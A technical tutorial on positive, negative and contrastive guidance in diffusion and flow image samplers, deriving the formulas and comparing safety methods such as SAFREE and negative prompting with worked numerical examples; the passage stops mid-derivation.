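# Positive and negative guidance in diffusion and flow samplers: pulling toward safe outputs and pushing away from unsafe ones

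## How guidance steers a diffusion or flow sampler

Diffusion models generate images, sounds, molecules and other objects by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Flow models do much the same along straighter paths, and the two families include text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Guidance steers such a model while it generates, without retraining it. At every step, the sampler (the procedure that turns noise into output) adds a correction that moves the unfinished sample toward something wanted or away from something unwanted. Researchers developed guidance to make images sharper and match their labels more closely. They later applied it to safety, because the same kind of correction can pull samples toward harmless content or push them away from nudity and violence. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion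 Models*, attribute most of the research interest in guidance that pushes samples away to safety concerns.

### From noise to an image

Training starts with a clean example $x_0$ and spoils it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

As the time $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the example remains. The network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training minimises the squared error of this prediction. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the prediction to remove a little of it, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels.

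The network cannot recover the exact noise, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. Under squared error its best prediction is the average, $\hat\epsilon = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t]$. Solving the noising equation for $x_0$ with that average gives the clean estimate:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}.$$

The clean estimate is the average of the clean outputs that the noisy sample could become, which may not be a plausible output. If the data consist of the two points −1 and +1, equally common, then the clean estimate at $x_t = 0$ is 0, a value that never occurs in the data. For the same reason, the clean estimate of an image is blurry early in sampling.

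The score is the gradient of the log density of noisy samples, $s = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$, the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. It is the noise prediction in other units. For one fixed clean example, $x_t$ is Gaussian around $\alpha_t x_0$, and the gradient of its log density works out to $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. Averaging over all the clean examples that could lie behind $x_t$ gives

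$$s = -\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma_t}, \qquad \hat x_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, s}{\alpha_t}.$$

The right-hand equation is Tweedie's formula. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives these conversions and one for velocity. A sampler written for one of these quantities can therefore use a network that predicts another.

Samplers differ in how much randomness they add. The deterministic sampler DDIM jumps to the clean estimate and then adds back the predicted noise at the next lower level, $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon$. The older DDPM adds fresh random noise at each step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with exact scores and very small steps, a whole family of samplers, from fully deterministic to very random, passes through the same density at every noise level, so the choice of sampler does not affect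 the distribution of final samples. This no longer holds when guidance is added.

### Flow models and velocity

A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a sample moves at each time. The usual choice of path is a straight line between a data point $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

The velocity along one such line is $x_1 - x_0$. The model again learns an average, $v = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_t]$, which gives the clean estimate $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v$.

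The straight path is a special case of the noising equation, with $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, so the conversions above apply. The average noise is $-t\,s$, and the clean estimate is $(x_t + t^2 s)/(1-t)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the velocity:

$$v = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,x_t - \frac{t}{1-t}\,s.$$

The velocity is thus an affine function of the score: a fixed multiple of it, plus a term that depends only on where the sample is. Take two predictions at the same point and time, one with a condition and one without. The position terms cancel:

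$$v_+ - v_0 = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,(s_+ - s_0).$$

Here $s_0$ and $v_0$ are the unconditional predictions, and $s_+$ and $v_+$ are the predictions under the wanted condition, which in safety work is a safe label or a harmless prompt. (The subscript in $s_0$ does not refer to the clean sample $x_0$.) The two differences point in exactly opposite directions, but only because time runs from data to noise, while the sampler runs backward and subtracts the velocity. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, build a safety method for flow models on this relation. A correction derived for the score must be multiplied by $t/(1-t)$ when it is applied to a velocity. This factor is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and about 0.11 at $t = 0.1$. It grows without limit near pure noise, so Choi and Yoon cap it.

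### Classifier guidance

Suppose a model generates images of every kind and the user wants only those that meet a condition $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p_t(x \mid c) = \frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(c \mid x)}{p(c)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on $x$:

$$s_+ = s_0 + \nabla_x \log p_t(c \mid x).$$

The added term is the gradient of a classifier, a network that estimates how probable the condition is given the noisy image. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained such a classifier on noised images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added its gradient at every sampling step.

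Under Bayes' rule, the classifier's gradient has a weight of 1. In initial experiments with an unconditional model, this weight was too weak. The classifier gave the finished samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class. Larger weights raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the images look right, but reduced their variety. As the weight increased from 1 to 10, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall (the share of real images that the generated ones cover) fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

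### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance needs a second network, which generally has to be trained on noisy images because off-the-shelf classifiers have never seen them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also worried that samples might score well on classifier-based measures merely by fooling classifiers, because following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack.

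Their remedy reads Bayes' rule in the other direction. If the conditional score is the unconditional score plus the classifier gradient, then the gradient is the difference of the two scores, $s_+ - s_0$, and one diffusion model can supply both. During training they replaced the label with an empty token at random, with a fixed probability, so that a single network learned to predict with and without it. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler uses

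$$s_0 + w\,(s_+ - s_0).$$

The same expression works for noise predictions, clean estimates and velocities. Each is an affine function of the score, and the weights $w$ and $1-w$ sum to one, so the position terms stay unchanged.

The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores equals a classifier's gradient only when the scores are exact. Ho and Salimans point out that a neural network's score estimates need not be the gradient of any function. In general, no classifier has a gradient equal to the difference between the two estimates, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee its output.

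In the expression above, $w = 0$ gives the unconditional model, $w = 1$ gives the plain conditional model, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. Reversing the sign of the added term pushes samples away from the condition instead of pulling them toward it, which is the idea behind negative prompting. Papers define $w$ differently. Ho and Salimans write the guided prediction as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so their $w = 0$ is the plain conditional model and their $w = 1$ corresponds to $w = 2$ here. Similarly, in classifier guidance, adding a gradient of weight 1 to a model that already receives the label amounts to $w = 2$. Weights defined in either of these ways need 1 added before they can be compared with $w$ here.

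### Tilted densities, and why guidance misses them

Tilting a density $p(x)$ by a factor $h(x)$ means multiplying the two and rescaling the result so that the total probability is one. This makes outputs with a large factor more common and those with a small factor rarer. For example, if two kinds of image are equally common and a classifier assigns them the wanted label with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, tilting by those probabilities gives a mix of 60% to 40%. Tilting by their cubes gives about 77% to 23%.

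In terms of scores, a tilt is an addition: the score of the new density is the old score plus $\nabla_x \log h(x)$, and the rescaling constant drops out. This makes the idea practical, since nobody could compute that constant for images. At each noise level, classifier-free guidance uses the score of

$$p_t(x)\,p_t(c \mid x)^w \;\propto\; p_t(x \mid c)\left(\frac{p_t(x \mid c)}{p_t(x)}\right)^{w-1}.$$

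The second form, which appears in *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026), multiplies the conditional density by a power of the ratio of a sample's density with the condition to its density without it. At $w = 1$ the exponent is zero, leaving only the conditional density.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show by counterexample that a guided sampler does not draw from this density at $t = 0$, the clean end. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ContrastiveCFG*, still write that DDIM with guided noise predictions samples from it.

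The problem arises at intermediate noise levels. A sampler reaches a target density if the score at every level belongs to the noised version of that target. Guidance instead tilts the two densities after noising them, which generally gives a different result from noising the tilted density. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the unconditional density is a Gaussian with variance 2 and the conditional one a Gaussian with variance 1, both centred on zero. With $w = 3$, the tilted density has variance 0.5. When signal and noise have equal weight ($\alpha_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 = 0.5$), noising the tilted density gives variance 0.75, but tilting the two noised densities gives 0.6, so the sampler follows the score of a distribution that is too narrow at that level.

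The example is simple enough to solve exactly, and their formulas give these variances for the finished samples:

| Weight $w$ | Tilted density | DDPM (random) | DDIM (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

The two samplers match each other and the target only at $w = 1$. At $w = 8$, the deterministic sampler, DDIM, has lost nearly all variety. The samplers can also get the position and shape of a distribution wrong, not only its width. In a second example, with two well-separated clusters, the tilted density is almost the same as the plain conditional density, but both samplers produce a shifted cluster, and DDIM's is also lopsided.

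Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided step of DDPM, the random sampler, equals a plain DDIM step toward the conditional density followed by a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics moves along a score, adds a little noise and, if it runs long enough at one noise level, settles into the corresponding density. Here the Langevin step uses a tilted density with weight $2w - 1$, so a guidance weight of 3 includes a correction toward a tilt of 5. The sampler doesn't stay at any noise level long enough to settle into that tilted density.

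In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the guided distribution for deterministic flows when the conditional density is a mixture of Gaussian clusters of the same shape and width, and the unconditional density is a single Gaussian of that shape and width at the point around which the clusters lie. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from that point by $w$, then shifts probability toward the output the sampler would reach from a starting noise of exactly zero. They tested the second effect on the image model FLUX-Klein-9B, with prompts whose samples split almost evenly between two variants at $w = 1$, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, the variant they predicted took a growing share, though the other survived even at high weights. They justify assuming a single unconditional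 Gaussian on the ground that unconditional models produce visibly poorer images, so a model with good unconditional output might behave differently.

A tilted density is therefore best treated as a target. It gives the direction in which guidance pushes, but only an experiment can show how far the samples end up from that target.

### The measures

Experiments on safe guidance measure how much unsafe content gets through and how much the safeguard degrades other outputs. The unsafe rate is the share of generated samples that a detector or a human judge marks as unsafe. The attack success rate is the same share, measured only on prompts written to defeat safeguards. For example, Choi and Yoon count an attack as successful when NudeNet, a nudity detector, flags the image. Both rates depend on the detector and its threshold, so they are rarely comparable across papers.

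The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ from real ones in the statistics of their features, as computed by a standard image-recognition network. Lower is better, and the score reflects both quality and variety. Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model had an FID of 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at weight 1 and 12.0 at weight 10. However, when they guided a model that already received the label, raising the gradient's weight from 1 to 10 worsened the FID from 4.6 to 9.1. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using their similarity in CLIP, a network trained to pair images with captions. Higher is better. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It is most useful in small synthetic examples where the target density is known exactly.

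## Attraction-only and contrastive guidance defined

Classifier-free guidance becomes a safety method when the condition it pulls toward describes safe outputs. Attraction-only guidance is the same formula, with $s_+$ taken under a safe condition:

$$s_0 + w\,(s_+ - s_0).$$

The network never has to make a prediction for an unsafe prompt or label, so the method is only as good as its safe condition. This condition can be a label, a prompt, or the user's own prompt with its unsafe part filtered out.

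If the developer marks each training image as safe or unsafe and trains the model with these labels, the label "safe" can serve as the safe condition at sampling time. Text-to-image models learn from captions instead, so their safe condition has to be text. A developer who writes the whole prompt can describe a harmless scene. In a public service, though, the user writes the prompt, and the developer can only add to it or alter it, most obviously by adding a phrase such as "without nudity".

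### Why "without" often fails

Koulischer and colleagues give the example prompt "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", for which Stable Diffusion almost always draws a man with a moustache. They blame the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into the numbers (the embedding) that condition the image model. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which handles negation poorly. If "without a mustache" and "with a mustache" have nearly the same embedding, $s_+$ points toward faces with moustaches, and raising $w$ only strengthens that pull.

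One remedy is to retrain the encoder on captions that contain negations, as in *TNG-CLIP* (2025). Its tests used prompts of the form "A without B" and measured separately how often the image included A and how often it left out B. With its original encoder, Stable Diffusion included A more often than with either of two negation-trained encoders, but it was much worse at leaving out B. One of the two, CoN-CLIP, left out B far more often but included A less often. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the negated concept from CLIP's embedding geometrically, which gave up to 37% higher accuracy than the baselines on 107 negated prompts. That test used GALIP, an image generator that is not a diffusion model and takes a single embedding for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion takes one embedding per token (a word or piece of a word), which the method does not yet support.

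Newer image models still often draw what a prompt excludes. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six of them on pairs of prompts, one asking for something and the other excluding it. Human raters judged 600 pairs of images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, and found the excluded thing in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. The models usually drew it in both images of a pair. They inverted the request, drawing the thing only when the prompt excluded it, in 3 of the 600 pairs.

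Gautam and colleagues also computed an automated score, which is the detectors' confidence that the thing is present when the prompt asks for it, minus their confidence when the prompt negates it. A perfect generator would score 1. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. The detectors miss many successes that people recognise, so the gap between models is more informative than the absolute scores. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 when the prompt used an antonym ("dirty" for "clean") and 0.027 when it used "no" or "not". Asking for a clean-shaven man is therefore probably better than asking for one without a moustache, though both scores are close to zero. All the prompts concerned harmless things, so the study does not measure how often "without nudity" fails.

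### Filtering the user's prompt: SAFREE

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds the tokens that pull the user's prompt toward an unsafe concept and changes their embeddings before the image model receives them. The method uses no negation and needs no retraining.

The developer first lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix $C$, and together they span an unsafe subspace. The matrix

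$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

projects any embedding onto that subspace, so $I - P_C$ keeps only the part of an embedding that lies outside it.

SAFREE then tests each token by leaving it out. Let $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ be the average embedding of all the tokens except token $i$. Its distance from the unsafe subspace is

$$d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i} \rVert.$$

A large distance means that removing token $i$ moves the prompt away from the unsafe concept, which suggests that the token contributes to that concept. SAFREE flags a token when its distance exceeds the average for the other tokens by more than 1%.

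A flagged token's embedding $p_i$ becomes $P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$, while the other tokens' embeddings stay the same. First, $I - P_C$ removes the unsafe part. Then $P_I$ projects the result onto the space spanned by the leave-one-out averages, which keeps it close to the original prompt. Because the two projections generally do not commute, this second projection can reintroduce some of the unsafe part.

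The filter also acts for only part of the sampling run. Yoon and colleagues set the number of filtered steps to

$$n = 10 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big),$$

where $p$ is the original prompt embedding, $p_{\text{proj}}$ is its projected version, and the cosine measures how similar the two are. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero and about 0.88 at two, the largest value its argument can take here. By this formula the filter acts for about 5 steps when projection barely changes the prompt, and for 9 at most. The sampler uses the original embedding for the rest.

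During the filtered steps, a last component compares the image model's internal low-frequency features, which carry layout and colour, under the original and filtered prompts, and scales some of them down. The text of *SAFREE* describes scaling down features that are weaker under the filtered prompt, but its equation scales down those that are stronger.

SAFREE is a form of attraction. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) writes it as ordinary classifier-free guidance with the filtered prompt in place of the user's, so $s_+$ here is the score under the filtered prompt. The unsafe phrases help construct that prompt, but the image model never makes a prediction from them.

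On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE cut the attack success rate for nudity from 83% to 11% on the Ring-A-Bell set of adversarial prompts, from 99% to 38% on P4D, and from 96% to 59% on MMA-Diffusion. Images for harmless captions matched their text about as well as before, with a CLIP score of 31.1 against 31.3. Finding the right tokens seems to matter more than how SAFREE replaces them. When Yoon and colleagues only swapped the flagged tokens for empty ones, without SAFREE's other components, the rates were 43% on P4D and 51% on MMA-Diffusion, the latter lower than the full method's 59%. They justify projection mainly by image quality, where the difference was small (an FID of 36.5 against 37.6).

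Filtering also has side effects. When Yoon and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised it in 35% of the images generated from prompts requesting it, down from 95%. GPT-4o's accuracy in recognising the styles of four other famous painters, which the filter should not have affected, fell from 95% to 85%.

SAFREE fixes its new embedding before sampling starts. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* instead adjusts the text embedding during sampling to improve the score that a safety function gives the clean estimate. The safe condition then depends on the emerging image, so it can respond to unsafe content that no single word in the prompt reveals.

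### Repulsion and the NOT operator

Reversing the sign of the guidance term gives repulsion-only guidance:

$$s_0 - w\,(s_- - s_0).$$

Here $s_-$ is the score under an unsafe condition $c_-$, and the target density is $p(x)/p(c_- \mid x)^w$. When $c_-$ is a text prompt and $w$ is fixed, this is the simplest form of negative prompting. It avoids the mustache problem because the negation is in the arithmetic, not the prompt, so the encoder only has to represent "a mustache", which it does well. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes negative prompting as linearly recombining the model's predictions, not merely "subtract[ing] words".

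Repulsion alone does not specify what to generate. That is acceptable for a model that generates a narrow range of images, as when Koulischer and colleagues remove one class from models of handwritten digits or small photographs. The unconditional distribution of a text-to-image model is too broad to be useful by itself, according to Chang and colleagues, so repulsion there usually accompanies a positive prompt.

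Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, ran into this problem when they defined a NOT operator for diffusion models. They observed that the negation of "dark" could be "bright", but could equally be random noise. Their operator therefore pairs the concept to avoid, $c_-$, with a wanted concept $c_+$:

$$p(x \mid c_+, \text{not } c_-) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\frac{p(c_+ \mid x)}{p(c_- \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid c_+)}{p(x \mid c_-)}.$$

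The second step applies Bayes' rule to the numerator and the denominator, and the extra factors of $p(x)$ cancel. The density ratio on the right favours images that are more probable under the wanted concept than under the unwanted one. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives $s_0 + s_+ - s_-$, and Liu and colleagues add a weight:

$$s_0 + w\,(s_+ - s_-).$$

Without the wanted concept, the density is $p(x)/p(c_- \mid x)$, whose score is $s_0 - (s_- - s_0)$. This is repulsion-only guidance at $w = 1$.

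The derivation makes two assumptions, which *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) states explicitly. The first is that the probability of an image lacking a concept is proportional to $1/p(c_- \mid x)$, when it is $1 - p(c_- \mid x)$. If two images show the unsafe concept with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001, their probabilities of lacking it are 0.9 and 0.999, but the reciprocals are 10 and 1,000. The operator therefore gives the second image 100 times the weight of the first, although both are very probably safe.

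The second assumption is that the concepts are independent given the image, so that the model's separate predictions for each can be combined. Gaudi and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, combining one prediction for the digit with one for the colour. The samples had the right digit and colour 98% of the time when the training set contained all combinations equally often, but only 86% of the time when some combinations were rarer. The model trained on the uneven set still produced the right pair almost every time when prompted for it directly. The experiment combined concepts with AND, but NOT relies on the same assumption. Ordinary image collections contain many such imbalances, so pushing away from one concept may also push away from whatever usually appears with it.

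Liu and colleagues had their best results with NOT on facial attributes with only two values. For instance, "not male" combined with "glasses" gave women wearing glasses. When they used AND and NOT to combine attributes, 93% of the faces had both right with two attributes, and 69% had all three right with three. They didn't try NOT on the positions of objects, because "not at this position" has no clear meaning.

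### Contrastive guidance in three forms

Contrastive guidance pulls toward $s_+$ and pushes away from $s_-$ at the same step. Its most general form has a separate weight for each:

$$s_0 + w_+(s_+ - s_0) - w_-(s_- - s_0).$$

The target density is $p(x)\,p(c_+ \mid x)^{w_+} / p(c_- \mid x)^{w_-}$. With two weights, a developer can strengthen the repulsion without changing the pull toward the user's prompt. Chang and colleagues use this form, with extra factors that vary during sampling. Kim and colleagues express Safe Latent Diffusion, an early safety method with an adaptive repulsion weight, in the same form.

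Setting both weights to $w$ cancels the two extra $s_0$ terms, leaving $s_0 + w(s_+ - s_-)$, the score of the NOT operator.

The form in common use has a more practical origin. Classifier-free guidance in a text-to-image model already runs the network with an empty prompt to obtain $s_0$. *VSF* (2025) credits the user community with the discovery that a negative prompt can go in the empty prompt's place, and *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (2025) dates negative prompting to the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. The formula becomes

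$$s_- + w\,(s_+ - s_-).$$

Developers did not need to change the sampler. If the user leaves the negative prompt blank, $s_-$ equals $s_0$ and the sampler performs ordinary classifier-free guidance.

The leading $s_-$ has a positive sign, so the formula seems to start from the unsafe prediction. Collecting terms shows what it does:

$$s_- + w\,(s_+ - s_-) \;=\; w\,s_+ - (w-1)\,s_- \;=\; s_+ + (w-1)(s_+ - s_-).$$

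At $w = 1$ the last term vanishes and only $s_+$ is left, so the negative prompt has no effect. Repulsion begins only above $w = 1$. The middle expression equals the general form with $w_+ = w$ and $w_- = w - 1$, so the repulsion weight is always one less than the attraction weight, and a user can't raise one without raising the other.

For any $w$, the equal-weight form adds $s_0 - s_-$, one extra unit of repulsion, to the replacement form. This term matters most at low weights, where it can be the only repulsion, and relatively little at high ones.

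Some papers write the replacement form in a way that hides this offset. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives it as the positive prediction plus $\phi$ times the difference between the positive and negative predictions, so $\phi = w - 1$. Yoon and colleagues follow Ho and Salimans's convention, so their weight is also $w - 1$. Papers also differ in what they call "negative prompting". Koulischer and colleagues use the name for the repulsion-only formula, while *VSF* uses it for the replacement form, so a result for "negative prompting" is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

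The text of the negative prompt also matters, because the guidance term contains only the difference between the two predictions. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* has a language model write a negative prompt that keeps the objects and scene of the user's prompt but violates a physical law. The shared content should then largely cancel, leaving a push against the violation. *ReNeg* (2024) learns a negative embedding directly instead of writing a negative prompt. An embedding learned on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked in other image and video models that share its text encoder.

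### A worked example and the cost of each form

Two-dimensional scores are enough to show how the formulas differ. Let $s_0 = (0,0)$, $s_+ = (1,0)$ and $s_- = (-0.5,1)$. The safe condition pulls to the right, and the unsafe one pulls upward and slightly to the left. At $w = 2$, attraction gives

$$(0,0) + 2\,(1,0) = (2,0).$$

For both contrastive forms, the difference $s_+ - s_-$ is $(1.5,-1)$. Equal weights give

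$$(0,0) + 2\,(1.5,-1) = (3,-2),$$

and the replacement form gives

$$(-0.5,1) + 2\,(1.5,-1) = (2.5,-1).$$

| Guidance | Formula | Result at $w=1$ | Result at $w=2$ | Network evaluations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | $s_0 + w(s_+ - s_0)$ | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Repulsion only | $s_0 - w(s_- - s_0)$ | (0.5, −1) | (1, −2) | 2 |
| Contrastive, equal weights | $s_0 + w(s_+ - s_-)$ | (1.5, −1) | (3, −2) | 3 |
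| Contrastive, replacement | $s_- + w(s_+ - s_-)$ | (1, 0) | (2.5, −1) | 2 |

Attraction never moves the sample downward, because $s_+$ has no vertical component. The downward movement in the other rows comes entirely from the unsafe score. Repulsion also moves the sample further right, because the unsafe condition pulls slightly to the left. At $w = 1$ the replacement form gives the same result as attraction, and at $w = 2$ it pushes the sample down half as far as the equal-weight form does. As in classifier-free guidance, the coefficients in every row sum to one, so the formulas also hold for the other kinds of prediction.

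The last column counts the predictions that the sampler needs at each step. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for NOT runs the network three times, for the wanted concept, the unwanted concept and no concept. Separate weights need the same three predictions. The replacement form needs only two, the same number as ordinary classifier-free guidance, so its repulsion adds no evaluations. (At $w = 1$, attraction and the replacement form need only one, because the other prediction drops out.)

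A third evaluation increases sampling time by nearly half. On one graphics card with 100 steps, Yoon and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per image for Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses three predictions, and 6.8 seconds for a model with previously edited weights that samples normally. SAFREE took 9.9 seconds, although its guidance formula contains only two predictions. This is probably because it compares internal features, which requires running the network on both the original and the filtered prompt.

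Each further concept to avoid costs another evaluation if it has its own term. For a digit 4 that is neither green nor pink, Gaudi and colleagues apply NOT twice and obtain

$$s_0 + 2\,s_{4} - s_{\text{green}} - s_{\text{pink}},$$

which takes four evaluations and doubles the weight on the digit. Listing all the unwanted concepts in a single negative prompt keeps the count at two, but they then share one weight.

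## Why adding repulsion can be stronger

Equal-weight contrastive guidance needs three network predictions per step, while attraction needs two. In the simplified case where every output is either safe or unsafe, both methods push in the same direction, and the extra prediction changes only the strength of the push.

### The two-class identity

Suppose safe and unsafe outputs make up shares $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ of what the base model generates, with nothing left over. Noising a mixture gives a mixture of the noised parts, so at every noise level

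$$p_t(x) = \pi_+\,p_t(x \mid +) + \pi_-\,p_t(x \mid -).$$

The safe posterior $r$ is the probability that a noisy sample belongs to the safe class:

$$r(x) = \frac{\pi_+\,p_t(x \mid +)}{p_t(x)}.$$

A score is the gradient of a density divided by that density. Applying this to the mixture gives

$$s_0 = r\,s_+ + (1-r)\,s_-.$$

The unconditional score is therefore an average of the two class scores, with each class counting in proportion to its probability at that point. Subtracting this from $s_+$, and then $s_-$ from it, gives the attraction and repulsion terms:

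$$s_+ - s_0 = (1-r)(s_+ - s_-), \qquad s_0 - s_- = r\,(s_+ - s_-).$$

Kim and colleagues prove an equivalent relation for clean estimates, and it holds for velocities too.

Attraction carries the factor $1-r$, the probability that the sample is unsafe. It applies 90% of the difference $s_+ - s_-$ at $r = 0.1$, but only 10% at $r = 0.9$. At $w = 1$, this fading is needed to turn the unconditional score into the safe one. Koulischer and colleagues likewise note that attraction is strongest far from the wanted condition.

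Repulsion is scaled by $r$ and attraction by $1-r$, so repulsion grows as attraction shrinks. Together they add up to the full difference, $s_+ - s_-$, which equal-weight contrast applies at every point. At the same weight, equal-weight contrast is therefore $1/(1-r)$ times as strong as attraction alone, which is 1.1 times at $r = 0.1$, 2 times at 0.5, 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99. The replacement form, $s_- + w(s_+ - s_-)$, is slightly weaker. It is $(w-r)/(w(1-r))$ times as strong as attraction, or 8.8 times at $r = 0.9$ and $w = 7.5$.

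The gap is also wide early in sampling if unsafe content is rare. Heavy noise makes it hard to tell which class a sample belongs to, so $r$ starts close to the fraction of the data that is safe. If 1% of the data is unsafe, attraction starts about one hundredth as strong as contrast, although the difference between the class scores is also small then.

The target densities differ in the same way. Attraction tilts the base density by $r^w$. Equal-weight contrast tilts it by

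$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^w,$$

a power of the odds that the sample is safe. The first tilt never exceeds 1, while the second has no upper limit (and can even leave a density with no finite total). Take two samples with $r = 0.9$ and $r = 0.99$, both very probably safe. At $w = 3$, attraction favours the second by a factor of 1.33. The odds are 9 and 99, so contrast favours it by a factor of 1,331.

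### Two Gaussians at one noise level

A one-dimensional example puts numbers on the difference. At some fixed noise level, let the safe samples follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, written $N(1,1)$, and the unsafe ones $N(-1,1)$, in equal shares. The classes are equally likely at $x = 0$, and

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

The class scores are $s_+ = 1-x$ and $s_- = -1-x$. Their difference is 2 everywhere, so contrast pushes every sample to the right with strength $2w$. Attraction pushes with strength $2w(1-r)$, which is $w$ at the boundary and only $0.036w$ at $x = 2$.

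At $w = 1$, attraction gives the safe conditional, $N(1,1)$, of which 15.9% lies below zero, where a sample is more likely to be unsafe than safe. Contrast multiplies the base density by $e^{2x}$, which gives

$$0.982\,N(3,1) + 0.018\,N(1,1).$$

Only 0.42% of this distribution lies below zero, and its mean is 2.96. Contrast has moved both classes two units to the right, so the small second component, which is the former unsafe class, is now where the safe class used to be.

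The difference is larger at $w = 10$. The attraction density peaks near 1.65, because $r^{10}$ is almost flat once $r$ is close to 1. The main contrastive component is centred at 21, twenty standard deviations from the safe class mean.

| Guidance | Weight | Mean | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| Attraction | 5 | 1.61 | 0.49% |
| Attraction | 10 | 1.84 | 0.011% |
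| Contrastive, equal weights | 0.5 | 1.76 | 8.0% |
| Contrastive, equal weights | 1 | 2.96 | 0.42% |
| Contrastive, equal weights | 10 | 21.0 | practically 0 |

### Can a larger attraction weight do the same?

At equal weights, contrast leaves about one fortieth as much probability below zero as attraction does. But the weights need not be equal. In the table, attraction at $w = 5$ leaves almost as little below zero as contrast at $w = 1$, and it moves the mean 0.61 from the safe mean, compared with 1.96 for contrast. The comparison is even less favourable to contrast at settings that move the mean by similar amounts, with attraction at $w = 10$ leaving 0.011% below zero and contrast at $w = 0.5$ leaving 8%.

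The identity explains why. Attraction with weight 10 is stronger than contrast with weight 1 wherever $r$ is below 0.9, and weaker only where the sample is already very probably safe. Raising the attraction weight concentrates the extra force on the samples that need it. Attraction can't easily reproduce the long shift to the right, since moving its peak to 3 would take a weight of about 405, but a safety method has no obvious use for that shift.

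So if there were only two classes and the scores were exact, the argument for repulsion would be weak. The unsafe score would add no information, since $s_0$, $s_+$ and $r$ determine it. The example also describes the target density at one noise level, and a guided sampler's outputs need not follow that density.

The case for repulsion is stronger with real models because their predictions contain errors. Attraction multiplies the error in $s_+ - s_0$ by its weight $w$, and at $r = 0.99$ it needs $w = 100$ to match contrast with a weight of 1. Contrast computes the larger difference $s_+ - s_-$ directly, so it can use a small weight.

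Large attraction weights also reduce variety and, according to *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026), often produce oversaturated artefacts. In text-to-image models, the positive prompt describes a whole scene, so raising $w$ strengthens everything in the prompt, including colours and objects, when the developer only wants to strengthen safety. A separate repulsion weight avoids this.

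### Content with neither label

Most images in a general collection have no safety label, and few would match a specific safe prompt. Let $q_+$, $q_-$ and $q_n$ be the probabilities that a noisy sample is safe by label, unsafe by label or neither, and let $s_n$ be the score of this remaining content. The unconditional score is now an average of three scores, and the attraction term becomes

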